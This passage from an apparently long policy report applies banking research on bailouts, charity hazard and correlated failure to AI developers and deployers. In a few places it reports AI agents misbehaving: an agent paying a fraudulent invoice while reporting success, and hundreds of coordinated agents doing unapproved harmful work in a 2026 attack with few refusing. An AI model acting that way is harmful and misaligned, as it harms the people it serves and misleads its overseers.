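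Other research on US banks suggests that government protection doesn't necessarily create moral hazard. Pernell and Jung's *Rethinking moral hazard* (2023) examined US banks from 1994 to 2015 and found that protection was associated with less risk-taking more often than with more. The two sociologists argue that cheap, stable deposits relieve the pressure on executives to chase profits. According to Axios' *Deposit insurance isn’t the moral hazard you think it is* (2023), banks with more than $100 billion in assets borrowed less relative to their capital and lent more prudently, though they held far more derivatives. Axios concludes that government involvement makes banks safer, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because large banks also face closer supervision and a bank that relies on insured deposits may already have been cautious.

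Moral hazard should be strongest at a bank close to failure, because its owners have little left to lose. *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) examines US banks in two periods that included financial crises, 1985 to 1994 and 2005 to 2014. On average, distressed banks reduced their borrowing and their observable risk. This shows that regulation, managers' own interests and other restraints can outweigh the temptation to gamble. The safety net may still have had an effect, since the banks might have cut back further without it.

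### Whose losses a rescue covers

International comparisons more often find that banks take more risk when a bailout seems likely. *Bailouts And Moral Hazard*, which covers 781 banks in 90 countries, reports that banks borrowed more and held riskier assets when they or their competitors seemed likely to get government support. Banks may even choose the same risks as one another so that a government has to rescue them together. *International evidence on government support and risk taking in the banking sector* (Brandao-Marques, Correa and Sapriza, 2013) found a similar link, which was weaker where rules limited the range of business a bank could do. But Laeven and Levine found that such limits were associated with more risk at banks with a powerful owner, so the limits are not a dependable remedy.

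Changes in bailout expectations offer a better test than differences between countries. VoxChina's *Let a Small Bank Fail* reports that confidence in guarantees fell when China departed from its usual practice of rescuing banks. This discouraged small banks from taking excessive risks but also caused distress at some of them. The 2024 study *Do Bank Resolution Reforms Reduce the Perception of Too-Big-To-Fail?* examines new rules for handling failing banks in 19 jurisdictions. Share returns suggested that smaller banks lost some of their implicit subsidy after the reforms, while large banks kept theirs. The smaller banks also reduced their risk-taking relative to large banks.

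Large US banks seem to have lost part of this advantage. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, estimate that investors saw a bailout of the largest US banks as much less likely after the 2008 crisis than before it. Adjusted for insolvency risk, these banks' wholesale borrowing costs rose by roughly 170%. An implicit guarantee can therefore weaken without disappearing, and may weaken in one country while persisting in another.

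An expected rescue can make banks take more risk, and the best German estimates suggest a substantial effect. But supervision and the prospect of future profits can offset it, and a badly planned withdrawal of a guarantee can make banks more reckless.

A guarantee would affect AI companies somewhat differently from banks. A software company that has borrowed little would save little on interest, and its charter value would hardly rise. The prospect of a rescue that preserved the value of its shares, or let its managers keep their jobs, would therefore make it less careful without the benefit that cheaper funding can bring to a bank.

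## Do AI companies have reason to expect a rescue?

In late 2026 several US politicians promised that taxpayers would not bail out the AI industry. They were mostly talking about investors, who could lose a great deal if the AI boom collapsed. But a government might also save a firm that cannot pay for an accident, or help the accident's victims directly. These forms of help affect a firm's motive to buy safeguards in different ways.

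### Investors, firms and victims

The 10% firm from the spending model has $100 million in assets and no debts, and it would be legally liable for an accident that did $1,000 million of harm. Without help, its owners stand to lose $100 million, so the firm spends $2.3 million on safeguards. The table shows what it would spend if its owners were certain of various kinds of help.

| What the government does | Owners' loss in an accident | Spending on safeguards | Expected harm |
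|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | $2.3 million | $10 million |
| Rescues investors after a market crash, but not after an accident | $100 million | $2.3 million | $10 million |
| Pays victims the $900 million that the firm cannot pay | $100 million | $2.3 million | $10 million |
| Pays victims $950 million and charges the firm only for the rest | $50 million | $1.6 million | $20 million |
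| Pays all the damages and lets the owners keep the firm | Nothing | Nothing | $100 million |

Relief for victims weakens a firm's motive to take care if it reduces what the firm owes, but not if the firm must first pay until it has nothing left. Rescuing the firm weakens that motive most, because the owners keep assets they would otherwise have lost. The table leaves out the risk of losing customers, which would give the firm some reason to take care even in the last row.

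Rescuing investors after a financial crash doesn't cover the cost of an accident, so it affects safety only indirectly. Lenders who expect a rescue charge less interest, which leads companies to build more data centres and run more agents. Doubling the number of agents without changing the safeguards would double the expected harm.

Cheap loans can also leave owners with less to lose. In the model, a firm with $500 million in assets and no debt spends $3.9 million on safeguards. If it owes lenders $400 million, its owners have only $100 million at stake, so they spend $2.3 million, and expected harm rises from $2 million to $10 million. The effect would be smaller if cheap loans also made the business more valuable to its owners.

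An accident could itself set off the crash, for instance by frightening investors away from every company that sells AI agents. A rescue meant for investors might then save the firm that caused the accident.

### The argument over an AI bailout

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would help to finance chips for data centres. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to the company (2026), an interviewer asked whether Friar meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she answered "Exactly". Friar had argued that investors were unsure how long AI data centres would last and that a guarantee would make loans much cheaper. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reports that she corrected herself on LinkedIn, writing that OpenAI was not seeking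 a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on November 6 that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, also ruled out a federal bailout. Unnamed officials said the same in Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

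Warren doubted these assurances. Nine days before Friar's remark, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit to AI data centres and to support US manufacturing with grants, loans or loan guarantees. Warren pointed out that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but had not rejected help for the whole industry, which would benefit OpenAI too. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI wanted public help with building costs, but no evidence that it expected help after an accident, since a guarantee on a data centre loan would not compensate people harmed by a faulty agent.

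In August 2026, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, also raised the question in a speech, asking "is this industry becoming another too big to fail?" He too was talking about finance. AI companies make commitments to data centres, which make commitments to energy suppliers, and Schmid feared that trouble at one point could spread to the rest. Other Federal Reserve officials sounded calmer in Reuters' *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). John Williams of the New York Fed did not see a bubble and noted that companies with high earnings were doing much of the borrowing. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed found the pace of investment worrying on its own, but added that many of the projects had only been announced, so a downturn would leave fewer useless buildings.

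In October, Representative Greg Casar (2026) introduced a House resolution opposing any bailout of insolvent AI companies, or of financial firms that fail because of their exposure to AI. It calls for ordinary bankruptcy or an orderly closure instead. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, led the resolution with Casar, and 11 colleagues joined them, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). The sponsors want the government to help workers, retirees and poor communities through a downturn, which is different from compensating people harmed by an AI system.

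Casar also wants executives who took excessive risks to pay penalties and give up their gains. If executives believed this would happen, it could affect safeguards more than the rest of the resolution, since fines and action against managers had some success at German banks.

The next month Senator Adam Schiff promised in the Wall Street Journal that taxpayers would not rescue the technology sector from a financial collapse (*No AI company is too big to fail*, 2026). Political Wire reported that he planned to put a similar resolution before the Senate (*Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution*, 2026). Campaigners were already pressing for such commitments. The Revolving Door Project urged Democrats to rule out public money under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). In a report for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group,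 Matthew Sherer advised policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a bailout (*No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*).

Schiff mentioned accidents in a single clause, warning that AI companies might be liable for damage done by their agents. He wanted companies to understand that nobody else would bear this risk. But if the damages exceed a company's assets and the government refuses to help, the victims bear the remaining losses.

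These promises show that politicians are worried about a bailout, but they aren't evidence that companies are counting on one. Schiff wrote only that investors "may" be assuming they will get one.

### Why a promise not to rescue may not be believed

Suppose rescuing a large AI company would cost taxpayers $50 billion, while its collapse would cost the economy $200 billion. Before anything goes wrong, the government does best to promise not to step in, so that the company and its lenders take care. Once the company is failing, the promise can no longer make anyone more careful, and breaking it would save the country $150 billion. Lenders can foresee this, so they have little reason to believe the promise.

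*Reconsidering Too Big to Fail*, a paper on US financial firms by the think tank American Action Forum, says a firm becomes too big to fail when lenders think that its failure would spread to others and that the government would act to prevent this. The paper's history gives lenders some reason to think so. In 1984 regulators had a procedure for closing failed banks, but they guaranteed every deposit at Continental Illinois, even those above the legal limit, because they feared a wider panic. In 2008 the Treasury used an existing fund to guarantee money market funds, which are not banks. A company therefore can't rule out a rescue just because no law provides for one.

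The argument for Casar's resolution also gives a reason to doubt its promise not to rescue AI companies. To show that the promise is urgent, Casar writes that ten or fewer AI-related companies are worth more than $27 trillion and that a collapse could do as much damage as the 2008 crisis. If that is true, Congress would find the promise very hard to keep. Even if the House adopted it, the resolution would only express an opinion and would not bind the Federal Reserve or a later Congress.

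Still, lenders can't be sure of a rescue. American Action Forum describes past US rescues as irregular and fairly rare. It adds that governments can reduce the need for them, for example with capital rules or procedures that let a firm fail without disrupting others. AI companies may be easier than banks to close in this way. A bank's failure can start a run on other banks within days, but a bankrupt AI company's models could keep working while a court looked for a buyer, as long as somebody paid for the computers.

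Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, sees no parallel between banks and technology giants, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. That is a fair description of start-ups, but the argument is weaker for a company whose models run in hospitals, banks and the armed forces. A government might care more about keeping those services running than about the industry's tradition of letting companies fail.

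### Charity hazard after an AI accident

A government may let a company fail but still be unable to ignore the people the company has hurt. *Charity hazard* is moral hazard caused by the expectation of disaster relief or emergency help, and it can arise even if nobody rescues the firm. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the term to developers of the most advanced AI and defines it broadly enough to include bailouts. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favours compulsory insurance for these developers. The paper describes the state as society's insurer of last resort, which cannot credibly refuse to help after a major disaster but often fails to charge the firms that create the risk.

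Trout sets two conditions for charity hazard in this industry. An AI catastrophe must be large enough to trigger an emergency response, and people must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up. He considers the first condition met until experts can rule out more of the disasters they warn about, such as a biological weapon attack or an AI agent that disables critical infrastructure. He thinks the second is becoming more likely because US administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as vital.

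The conditions fit a bailout better than they fit relief. Relief for victims seems to need only the first condition, because a government would send doctors and engineers to a disaster whether or not it valued the company responsible. Managers who think a disaster very unlikely may also give it little weight, with or without the prospect of a rescue.

Help could also take less obvious forms than a bailout. Trout mentions emergency teams that contain the damage, and favourable loans or government contracts that help an important industry recover. A company could receive such a contract without being insolvent and without anyone calling it a rescue.

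The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests that this help can be limited when the culprit is obvious. From what he calls a cursory look, Trout concludes that the responsible companies received little charity. But they relied on the government's emergency services and funds, even if they eventually repaid the money. This is the arrangement in the table that preserves a firm's motive to take care, since the state acts quickly but the firm still pays.

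An AI accident could be harder to bill for than the oil spill. Everyone knew which well was leaking, but investigators might struggle to trace an AI agent's failure to one company. The companies behind the spill were also able to pay very large sums. One oil spill is weak evidence in any case, and Trout calls for research on how often governments provide such charity when someone is clearly responsible.

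Public anger after an accident could make firms more careful. Trout considers a possible "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at a US nuclear power plant. If companies expect strict new rules after such an accident, he argues, they have less reason to expect a bailout.

Suppose a large developer expects to pay only $100 million of the $1 billion harm from an accident, because victims cannot trace the rest to it. If it also expects the accident to lead to new rules that would cost it another $100 million, it spends $3.0 million on safeguards instead of $2.3 million, and expected harm falls from $10 million to $5 million. Even if public relief halved the damages it owed, it would still stand to lose $150 million and would take more care than a developer that expected neither relief nor new rules.

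But new rules would also hit competitors that had done nothing wrong. If the rules cost the whole industry $500 million, the developer in the example ignores the $400 million that its rivals would pay. Trout sees this as a free-rider problem, in which one careless company can damage the reputation of all. A government can also both help and punish an industry, as the United States did when it rescued its banks in 2008 and passed the Dodd-Frank Act two years later.

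### Which firms could expect help

A leading developer has the most reason to expect a rescue, because governments and many businesses depend on its models. Yet Trout finds little sign that the major developers are judgment-proof in the usual sense of being unable to pay damages. They could pay for most accidents themselves, so the prospect of a rescue from bankruptcy would matter mainly for the very largest accidents. A government could also save the models without saving the shareholders. When the US government rescued the bank Continental Illinois, it took a stake of nearly 80% and forced out the managers.

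A rescue of investors might not go to the developer. Warren cites a report that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, while OpenAI showed comparatively little debt of its own. If the boom collapsed, the government might rescue those partners or their lenders, who do not decide how carefully OpenAI tests its models.

Large deployers could expect help for reasons unrelated to AI. A big bank might hope for a rescue because it is a bank, and a hospital might expect the state to keep it open because patients need it. Such expectations could weaken their motive to buy AI safeguards, even if nobody regarded the AI industry as too big to fail. However, the hospital's managers could still lose their jobs, and the bank's supervisors could still intervene.

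Nobody would rescue a small payment company like Firm B. If its agent emptied a few thousand accounts, the customers would probably receive no disaster relief either. But Firm B may be judgment-proof, which weakens its motive to buy safeguards much as an expected rescue would. The remedies differ because a believable promise of no bailout could make a leading developer more careful but would not affect Firm B, which never expected a bailout.

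### How researchers could measure the effect

No study has yet measured whether the prospect of a rescue changes what companies spend on AI safeguards. The case for such an effect rests on economic reasoning and the evidence from banks.

To test whether expecting a rescue leads AI companies to take more risk, researchers would first need to know how much help each company expects. For banks, they have compared credit ratings with borrowing costs, because a rating reflects both a bank's own health and the public support it is likely to receive. The same method might work for AI companies that issue bonds, but large companies often borrow at low rates for reasons unrelated to a rescue. American Action Forum also cites evidence that lenders to banks expect rescues of the whole sector rather than of particular firms. If lenders to AI companies think the same way, comparing one AI company with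 another would not reveal that expectation. A bond price alone also cannot show whether lenders expect help after a financial crash or after an accident.

Researchers would also need several years of records on each company's safeguards, such as spending on tests, the share of risky actions that humans approve, and the time it takes to shut a system off. Finally, they would need an event that changed the chance of a rescue without changing the danger from AI. The end of the German savings banks' guarantee was a similar event in banking. Friar's remark affected the debate for only a few days, too short a time for a company to change its safeguards. A law that barred federal agencies from helping AI companies after an accident would be a better test.

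If expected help had been making companies careless, such a law should make the leading developers strengthen their defences against catastrophes. It should have much less effect on their precautions against small errors, such as a wrong refund, because they never expected the government to pay for such errors. Small deployers with no hope of a rescue would provide a comparison group, since the law should not change their spending.

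## What changes when many deployers can fail at once?

No government would rescue one small deployer, but it might have to help if 100 of them failed on the same day. Suppose each of 100 deployers has a 1% chance of a serious AI accident in a given year. On average one of them has an accident, whether or not the accidents are linked. The link changes how the accidents are spread:

| | Accidents are independent | All accidents come from one shared flaw |
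|---|---|---|
| Average number of accidents a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no accidents | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more | Less than one in ten million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 firms have one | Practically zero | 1% |

With a shared flaw, accidents happen in fewer years. The 100 firms would have an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without an accident, so a regulator who only counted accidents could mistake luck for safety. Real firms fall between the two columns. If half of each firm's risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the chance that all 100 failed together in a given year would be about 0.5%.

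### Why no firm pays for its part in the danger

Linked accidents do more harm on average than independent ones only if they make each other worse. Suppose an accident at one payment company does $10 million of harm when it happens alone. That harm rises by $0.1 million for each additional company that fails at the same time, because customers have fewer working services to turn to and investigators are busy elsewhere. If the accidents are independent, the 100 companies do about $10 million of expected harm a year. If one flaw causes all the accidents, expected harm is about $20 million a year, although the average number of accidents is the same.

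Suppose one company switches to a different model that is just as likely to fail, but at different times from the common model. The expected harm from its own accidents falls by about $100,000 a year. The expected harm from accidents at the other 99 companies also falls by about $100,000 in total, because one fewer company fails alongside them. Even a company that paid for all the harm from its own accidents would therefore get only half the benefit of switching. A company that paid for 10% of that harm would save about $10,000 a year. If switching cost $50,000 a year, it would stay with the common model, even though switching would reduce total expected harm by about $200,000 a year.

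A mass failure can also reduce the share of the harm that each firm bears, because customers have less reason to leave if every rival has had the same accident. Managers can blame the common supplier too. Self-interest therefore protects less well against shared accidents than against accidents at a single firm.

### Why banks may choose to fail together

Banks may have a reason to take the same risks as their rivals. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer argue that a regulator's best response to bank failures depends on how many banks fail. If only a few fail, the surviving banks can buy them. If many fail, there are too few buyers, and the regulator does best to rescue some or all of them. A bank that expects this is more likely to be rescued if it fails when others do, so it has a reason to make the same investments as other banks. This incentive is stronger for small banks, which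 could not expect a rescue if they failed alone.

The chance to buy a failed rival cheaply, by contrast, encourages banks to differ from one another, because only a bank that survives can take it. In later work, the same two economists considered a regulator that helps the survivors buy failed banks instead of rescuing the failed ones. The two policies have similar effects after a crisis, but helping the survivors gives banks a reason to differ beforehand.

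Chari (2014) gives a numerical example in *Too Correlated to Fail*. Banks can lend to home buyers in New York, in Florida or in both. A $1 mortgage pays back $1.50 unless the borrower defaults. Normally 10% of borrowers default, but 30% default in a state whose housing market collapses. Each state has a 5% chance of a collapse, and the two markets never collapse together. The government pays off all failed mortgages if more than 25% of the country's mortgages fail, and otherwise does nothing.

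If every bank splits its money between the states, at most 20% of mortgages fail and the government never steps in. But suppose all the other banks lend only in New York. One remaining bank can copy them or split its money, and it gets back the following for each dollar it lends:

| | No collapse (90%) | New York collapses (5%) | Florida collapses (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lends only in New York | $1.35 | $1.50, less a tax to fund the rescue | $1.35 |
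| Splits its money | $1.35 | $1.50, less the same tax | $1.20 |

A bank that copies the others never does worse and sometimes does better. The rescue has removed the advantage of spreading risk, because a New York collapse no longer hurts anyone who lent there. The average gain from copying is small, less than a cent per dollar.

The rescue makes herding possible but not certain, because if all the other banks split their money, the last one should too. Chari also argues that limits on bank size would not help, because many small banks with the same loans can cause the same crisis as one large bank. He recommends testing how the whole banking system, as well as each bank, would cope with a shock.

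### A minimum reserve as the remedy

In Chari's example, the rule for rescues is fixed in advance. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, explain why a government might follow such a rule even if it would rather not. The government's main tool is a cut in interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper for everyone. The cut harms the rest of the economy about as much whether it saves one bank or 100, so it is worth making only when many banks are in trouble. A cautious bank then earns less than its rivals in good times and gains little in a crisis. If banks in the model can choose when they are most likely to fail, they all choose the same times.

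Suppose a bank will need $100 in a crisis to keep its projects going, and lenders will provide $60 at normal interest rates. A bank that expects no help must keep $40 in reserve. If it expects a rate cut that would let it borrow $80, it keeps only $20 and invests the other $20. Once all banks have done this, the central bank must either cut rates or let the banks all shrink at once.

The best rule in the model is a minimum reserve. For every dollar a bank will need in a crisis, it must hold at least 1 − ρ₀ dollars, where ρ₀ is the amount it could borrow at normal interest rates. In the example the minimum is $40. If every bank meets it, all of them can survive without a rate cut, so the central bank has no reason to make one. A law requiring this reserve would therefore stop banks from counting on a rescue, which a promise of no bailout often fails to do. A subsidy for reserves would make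 things worse in this model, because banks would use the money to grow.

The rule works only if the reserves hold their value in a crisis. Banks may fill them with cheap assets that don't, and the more banks do this, the safer it is for each of them, because a rescue becomes more likely. In an earlier version of the paper, Farhi and Tirole therefore combined the minimum with monitoring of asset quality.

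For an AI deployer, the closest equivalent to a bank's liquid reserve may be a way to keep working when the AI system fails. Suppose 100 hospitals run their appointments and prescriptions on one model. If only one hospital lacks a backup, its managers have to deal with the consequences, but if they all lack one, the state will probably send staff and money, so each hospital has less reason to pay for its own. Requiring every hospital to be able to work for three days without the model would reduce the need for emergency help. This is an inference from a theory about banks, and nobody has tested it on hospitals or AI.

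### Should the rule be stricter for large firms?

*Does Size Matter?* (Dávila and Walther, 2017) argues that a large bank has an extra reason to take risks. Ten small banks that fail together may do as much damage as one bank ten times as large. But each small bank knows that its own borrowing hardly affects the size of a rescue, while the large bank knows that borrowing more will force the government to provide more help. The large bank therefore borrows more than a small bank would, and the prospect of a larger rescue encourages the small banks to borrow more as well.

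When Dávila and Walther fitted their model to US data, it explained about half the difference in borrowing between large and small banks. It also predicted that if the five largest banks' share of all bank assets rose from 50% to 70%, banks' debts would rise from 90.1% to 93.6% of their assets.

In the model, the right level of borrowing is the same for banks of every size, so one debt limit suits them all. The limit forces large banks to change more because they would otherwise borrow more. If the government used a tax instead, large banks would have to pay an extra 0.4% on each dollar of debt. Farhi and Tirole reach a related conclusion in a different way. If supervision is expensive, they would concentrate it on the institutions that the government would be most tempted to rescue.

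These results partly conflict with Chari's view that size is irrelevant, and with Acharya and Yorulmazer's finding that small banks have more reason to herd. But the models describe different choices. A small bank benefits from doing what other banks do, while a large bank can increase the rescue by itself. In AI, a developer whose model runs in thousands of companies might expect its failure to force a government to act, while Firm B might expect help only because so many others had failed with it. The same minimum safeguards could apply to both, with more frequent inspections for the developer.

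### Signs that rescues depend on the crowd

The theory assumes that governments treat a failing bank more gently when other banks are weak. Brown and Dinç, in *Too Many to Fail?*, tested this on the largest banks in 21 emerging markets between 1994 and 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks, and they acted faster when the rest of the banking system was sound. The rate of takeovers and closures was about 15% to 40% higher in a country whose other banks were fairly strong (the 75th percentile of health) than in one where they were fairly weak (the 25th). The link remained after they adjusted for financial crises and the state of the economy. Delaying a bank's closure is less generous than bailing it out, but it still gives the owners time they would not have had if their bank had failed alone.

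Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, looked for the same expectation among investors. They used put options, contracts that pay out if a share falls below a set price and so insure against a crash. An investor can insure a group of bank shares one by one, or buy a single option on the whole group. Separate options cost more because they also pay out when one bank crashes alone. The difference in cost should shrink when bank shares move together, as they did in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

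Instead, the difference in cost grew. From 2003 until the crisis began, insuring the banks separately never cost more than 3.3 cents extra per dollar insured, compared with insuring them as a group. In March 2009 it cost 12.4 cents extra. Kelly and colleagues conclude that investors expected the government to prevent a collapse of the whole sector but not necessarily the failure of any one bank, which made insurance for the group unusually cheap. The difference grew by an average of 31% in the five days after announcements that made a rescue more likely, and shrank by 38% after announcements that made one less likely. The researchers estimate that the expected guarantee was worth an average of $282 billion to shareholders, though this figure depends on their pricing model.

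Technology shares fell about as far between 2000 and 2002, and Kelly and colleagues found no similar gap in the price of insuring them. Investors apparently did not expect a rescue of the sector. The same test could show whether they now expect one for AI companies.

Neither study shows that banks deliberately became alike. There is stronger evidence that governments and investors treat a group of banks differently from a single bank than that bank managers plan with this in mind.

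### Firms can become alike without expecting a rescue

A simpler reason for AI deployers to make the same choice is that one model may be the best. In the example of the 100 payment companies, suppose the most popular model has a 0.8% chance of causing an accident in a year, while each of its many rivals has a 1% chance. A company that pays the same amount for an accident however many others fail will choose the popular model. If all 100 do so, the average number of accidents falls from 1 to 0.8 a year, but expected harm rises from about $10 million to about $16 million because the accidents all happen together. The shared choice would be as good for society as a varied one only if the popular model were about half as likely to fail as its rivals.

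Many deployers can fail at once when they rely on the same or very similar models, a problem called *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising it in 2021. They showed that a shared method of scoring people can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than separate, less precise judgements. Nobody in their model hopes for a bailout, so a believable promise not to rescue anyone would not solve the problem.

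AI systems may also fail together because they adapt to rewards for acting alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes agents that act alike by default from agents that become more or less alike because they are rewarded for it, and reports experiments in which AI agents did adjust to such rewards. A firm that buys two different models might therefore find that they act more alike in use than they did in tests.

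### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several suppliers protects firms only if the suppliers' models fail at different times. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked this with three sets of data:

| Data | Models | Agreement when both models are wrong | Agreement expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,032 multiple-choice questions | 349 | 42% | 13% |
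| 14,042 multiple-choice questions | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| 1,800 pairs of a CV and a job | 20 | Not comparable, because models gave ratings | Not comparable |

Models also tended to misjudge the same CVs, as measured against human ratings. On the multiple-choice questions, models from the same company made more similar mistakes. But in all three sets, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

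The comparison with random guessing exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and unrelated models would tend to choose them too. A higher rate of agreement when both models are wrong also doesn't have to mean more shared mistakes. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 10% of questions and give the same answer on half of those, while two strong models are both wrong on 3% and give the same answer on four fifths of those. The strong models share a wrong answer on only 2.4% of questions, compared with 5% for the weak models.

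Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so agreement between employers is not always an error. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere, and they warn against relying on the comparison with farms that plant a single crop. Raghavan helped develop the 2021 theory, so their objection takes it into account. But their argument is about fairness in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it has less bearing on accidents that do more harm when they happen at the same time.

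More capable models also acted more alike in a study of trading. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 market situations in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They removed the part of each model's trading that was a sensible response to a gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how closely the remaining behaviour matched in each of the 21 possible pairs of models. Pairs with higher average capability matched more closely, while sharing a provider made no detectable difference.

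The reason this matters is a formula for what happens when many agents act at once. If the leftover behaviour of each agent has variance σ² and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of the average of N agents is

(1 − ρ) · σ² / N + ρ · σ².

Adding agents shrinks the first part towards zero but does not change ρ · σ². In the experiment, ρ · σ² was about half the variance of a single model, so even an unlimited number of such models would cancel out only about half of that variance.

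The finding on providers is less certain than the finding on capability. Seven models yield only 21 overlapping pairs, which is too few to rule out a modest effect. Kim and colleagues found one using far more data. Most of the seven models were also small and inexpensive. A company that switches to a different provider may therefore gain some protection, but probably less than it expects.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a whole market. With accurate information, prices came closer to the true value as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when all the agents read the same false commentary that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than it seemed, prices ended up five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders alone. The experiment shows that a shared source of information can make agents fail together even if each has done well in its own tests.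 Each simulated market used one kind of model, so the experiment cannot show how much a mixture would have helped.

Models can also inherit weaknesses from one another. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that models shared more weaknesses after being trained on the outputs of the same "teacher" model. A regulator who only counted the brands in use would miss these shared weaknesses.

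Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the structure of the text that 38 models wrote in reply to ordinary prompts. Models whose text was less similar were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of tests. Groups of five models chosen for this variety gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The effect is modest, but a deployer could use the method without knowing how the models were built.

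### From wrong answers to failures in use

Two models that choose the same wrong answer on a test, where mistakes harm nobody, might still fail at different times when they handle payments. Firms add their own instructions, data and safeguards, which can make the same model behave differently from one firm to another. But if every firm buys the same fraud filter, for instance, even different models can behave alike.

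Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can affect several fields at once. They add that developers and regulators struggle to track all of a model's uses, which would make it harder to warn the affected firms.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at overlapping times on one day in September 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. OpenAI blamed a routing error for its outage, and nobody established a common cause. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* contrasts this with a June 2025 outage that affected both Google Cloud and Cloudflare. The two vendors are separate but shared a dependency, so a customer who had bought from both for safety would have lost both services.

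*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines how insurers could cover AI agents, lists reliance on a handful of model providers as a possible cause of many claims at once. It adds that each provider runs several kinds of model and that most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider. These backups can help during outages, but they take over only when someone notices a failure. An agent fooled by a fraudulent invoice sends the money and reports success, so the firm doesn't know to switch.

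No one has yet documented a case in which many independent deployers suffered the same harmful AI error at the same time. The closest real case is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Tieman and Markou describe hundreds of agents working together on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and say few of the agents refused. Those agents came from one developer and could coordinate, so the attack provides little evidence about 100 separate companies.

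### Could a uniform floor add a shared weakness?

Minimum safeguards might themselves make firms more alike. If a law required every payment company to install the same approved filter, an attacker who found a way through it could use that method against all of them.

Suppose the 100 companies each start with an independent 1% risk of failure, for a total expected harm of about $10 million a year. The required filter cuts each company's own risk to 0.2% but has a 0.1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes them all fail together. Expected harm falls to about $4 million, half of it from the hidden flaw, so the floor is still worthwhile before counting its cost. The objection would succeed, with the floor doing more harm than good, only if a mass failure cost more than about $8 billion, four times the $2 billion assumed so far. That could be true of power grids or hospitals, where people depend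 on the working sites to cover for those that fail.

The objection also assumes that the companies were different to begin with. If all 100 already use the same model without an approval step, one fraudulent invoice could fool every agent and cause every company to lose money. If each company must instead have an employee approve payments to new recipients, and each employee independently misses the fraud one time in ten, about ten companies lose money. This minimum safeguard makes the companies less likely to fail together, even though they all follow the same rule. The benefit would largely disappear if all the employees relied on the same AI tool to check the invoices.

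A floor can require a result without prescribing one product to achieve it. For example, it might bar agents from paying a new recipient until something other than the agent has checked the payment. One company could have an employee check, another could phone the customer, and a third could use a separate program. Farhi and Tirole's minimum reserve similarly sets how much a bank must be able to pay in a crisis but leaves it some choice about how.

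Open methods don't guarantee variety, though. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents write 48 versions of one program from the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Many of the versions still failed in the same ways. Companies that are free to choose may also settle on the same product because it is the cheapest one that passes the official test. If the test misses a flaw in that product, they will all have that flaw.

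A regulator would therefore need to look at the whole group as well as each firm. Chari proposes testing the banking system as a whole, and Ross and colleagues similarly call for audits of how far AI models fail together. An inspector could send the same harmless trial invoice to many companies and count how many agents pay it. If 90 of 100 paid, each company might still have met every written requirement, but the regulator would know that the requirements had to change.

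## Could liability, insurance or taxes replace a minimum standard?

A regulator who sets minimum safeguards must know which safeguards work. With liability, insurance or taxes, the regulator can let each firm choose its own safeguards and make it pay for the harm it does or might do. These tools could replace a minimum standard only if they changed the behaviour of the least careful firms, which cause most of the harm in the spending model.

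### What the threat of a lawsuit can do

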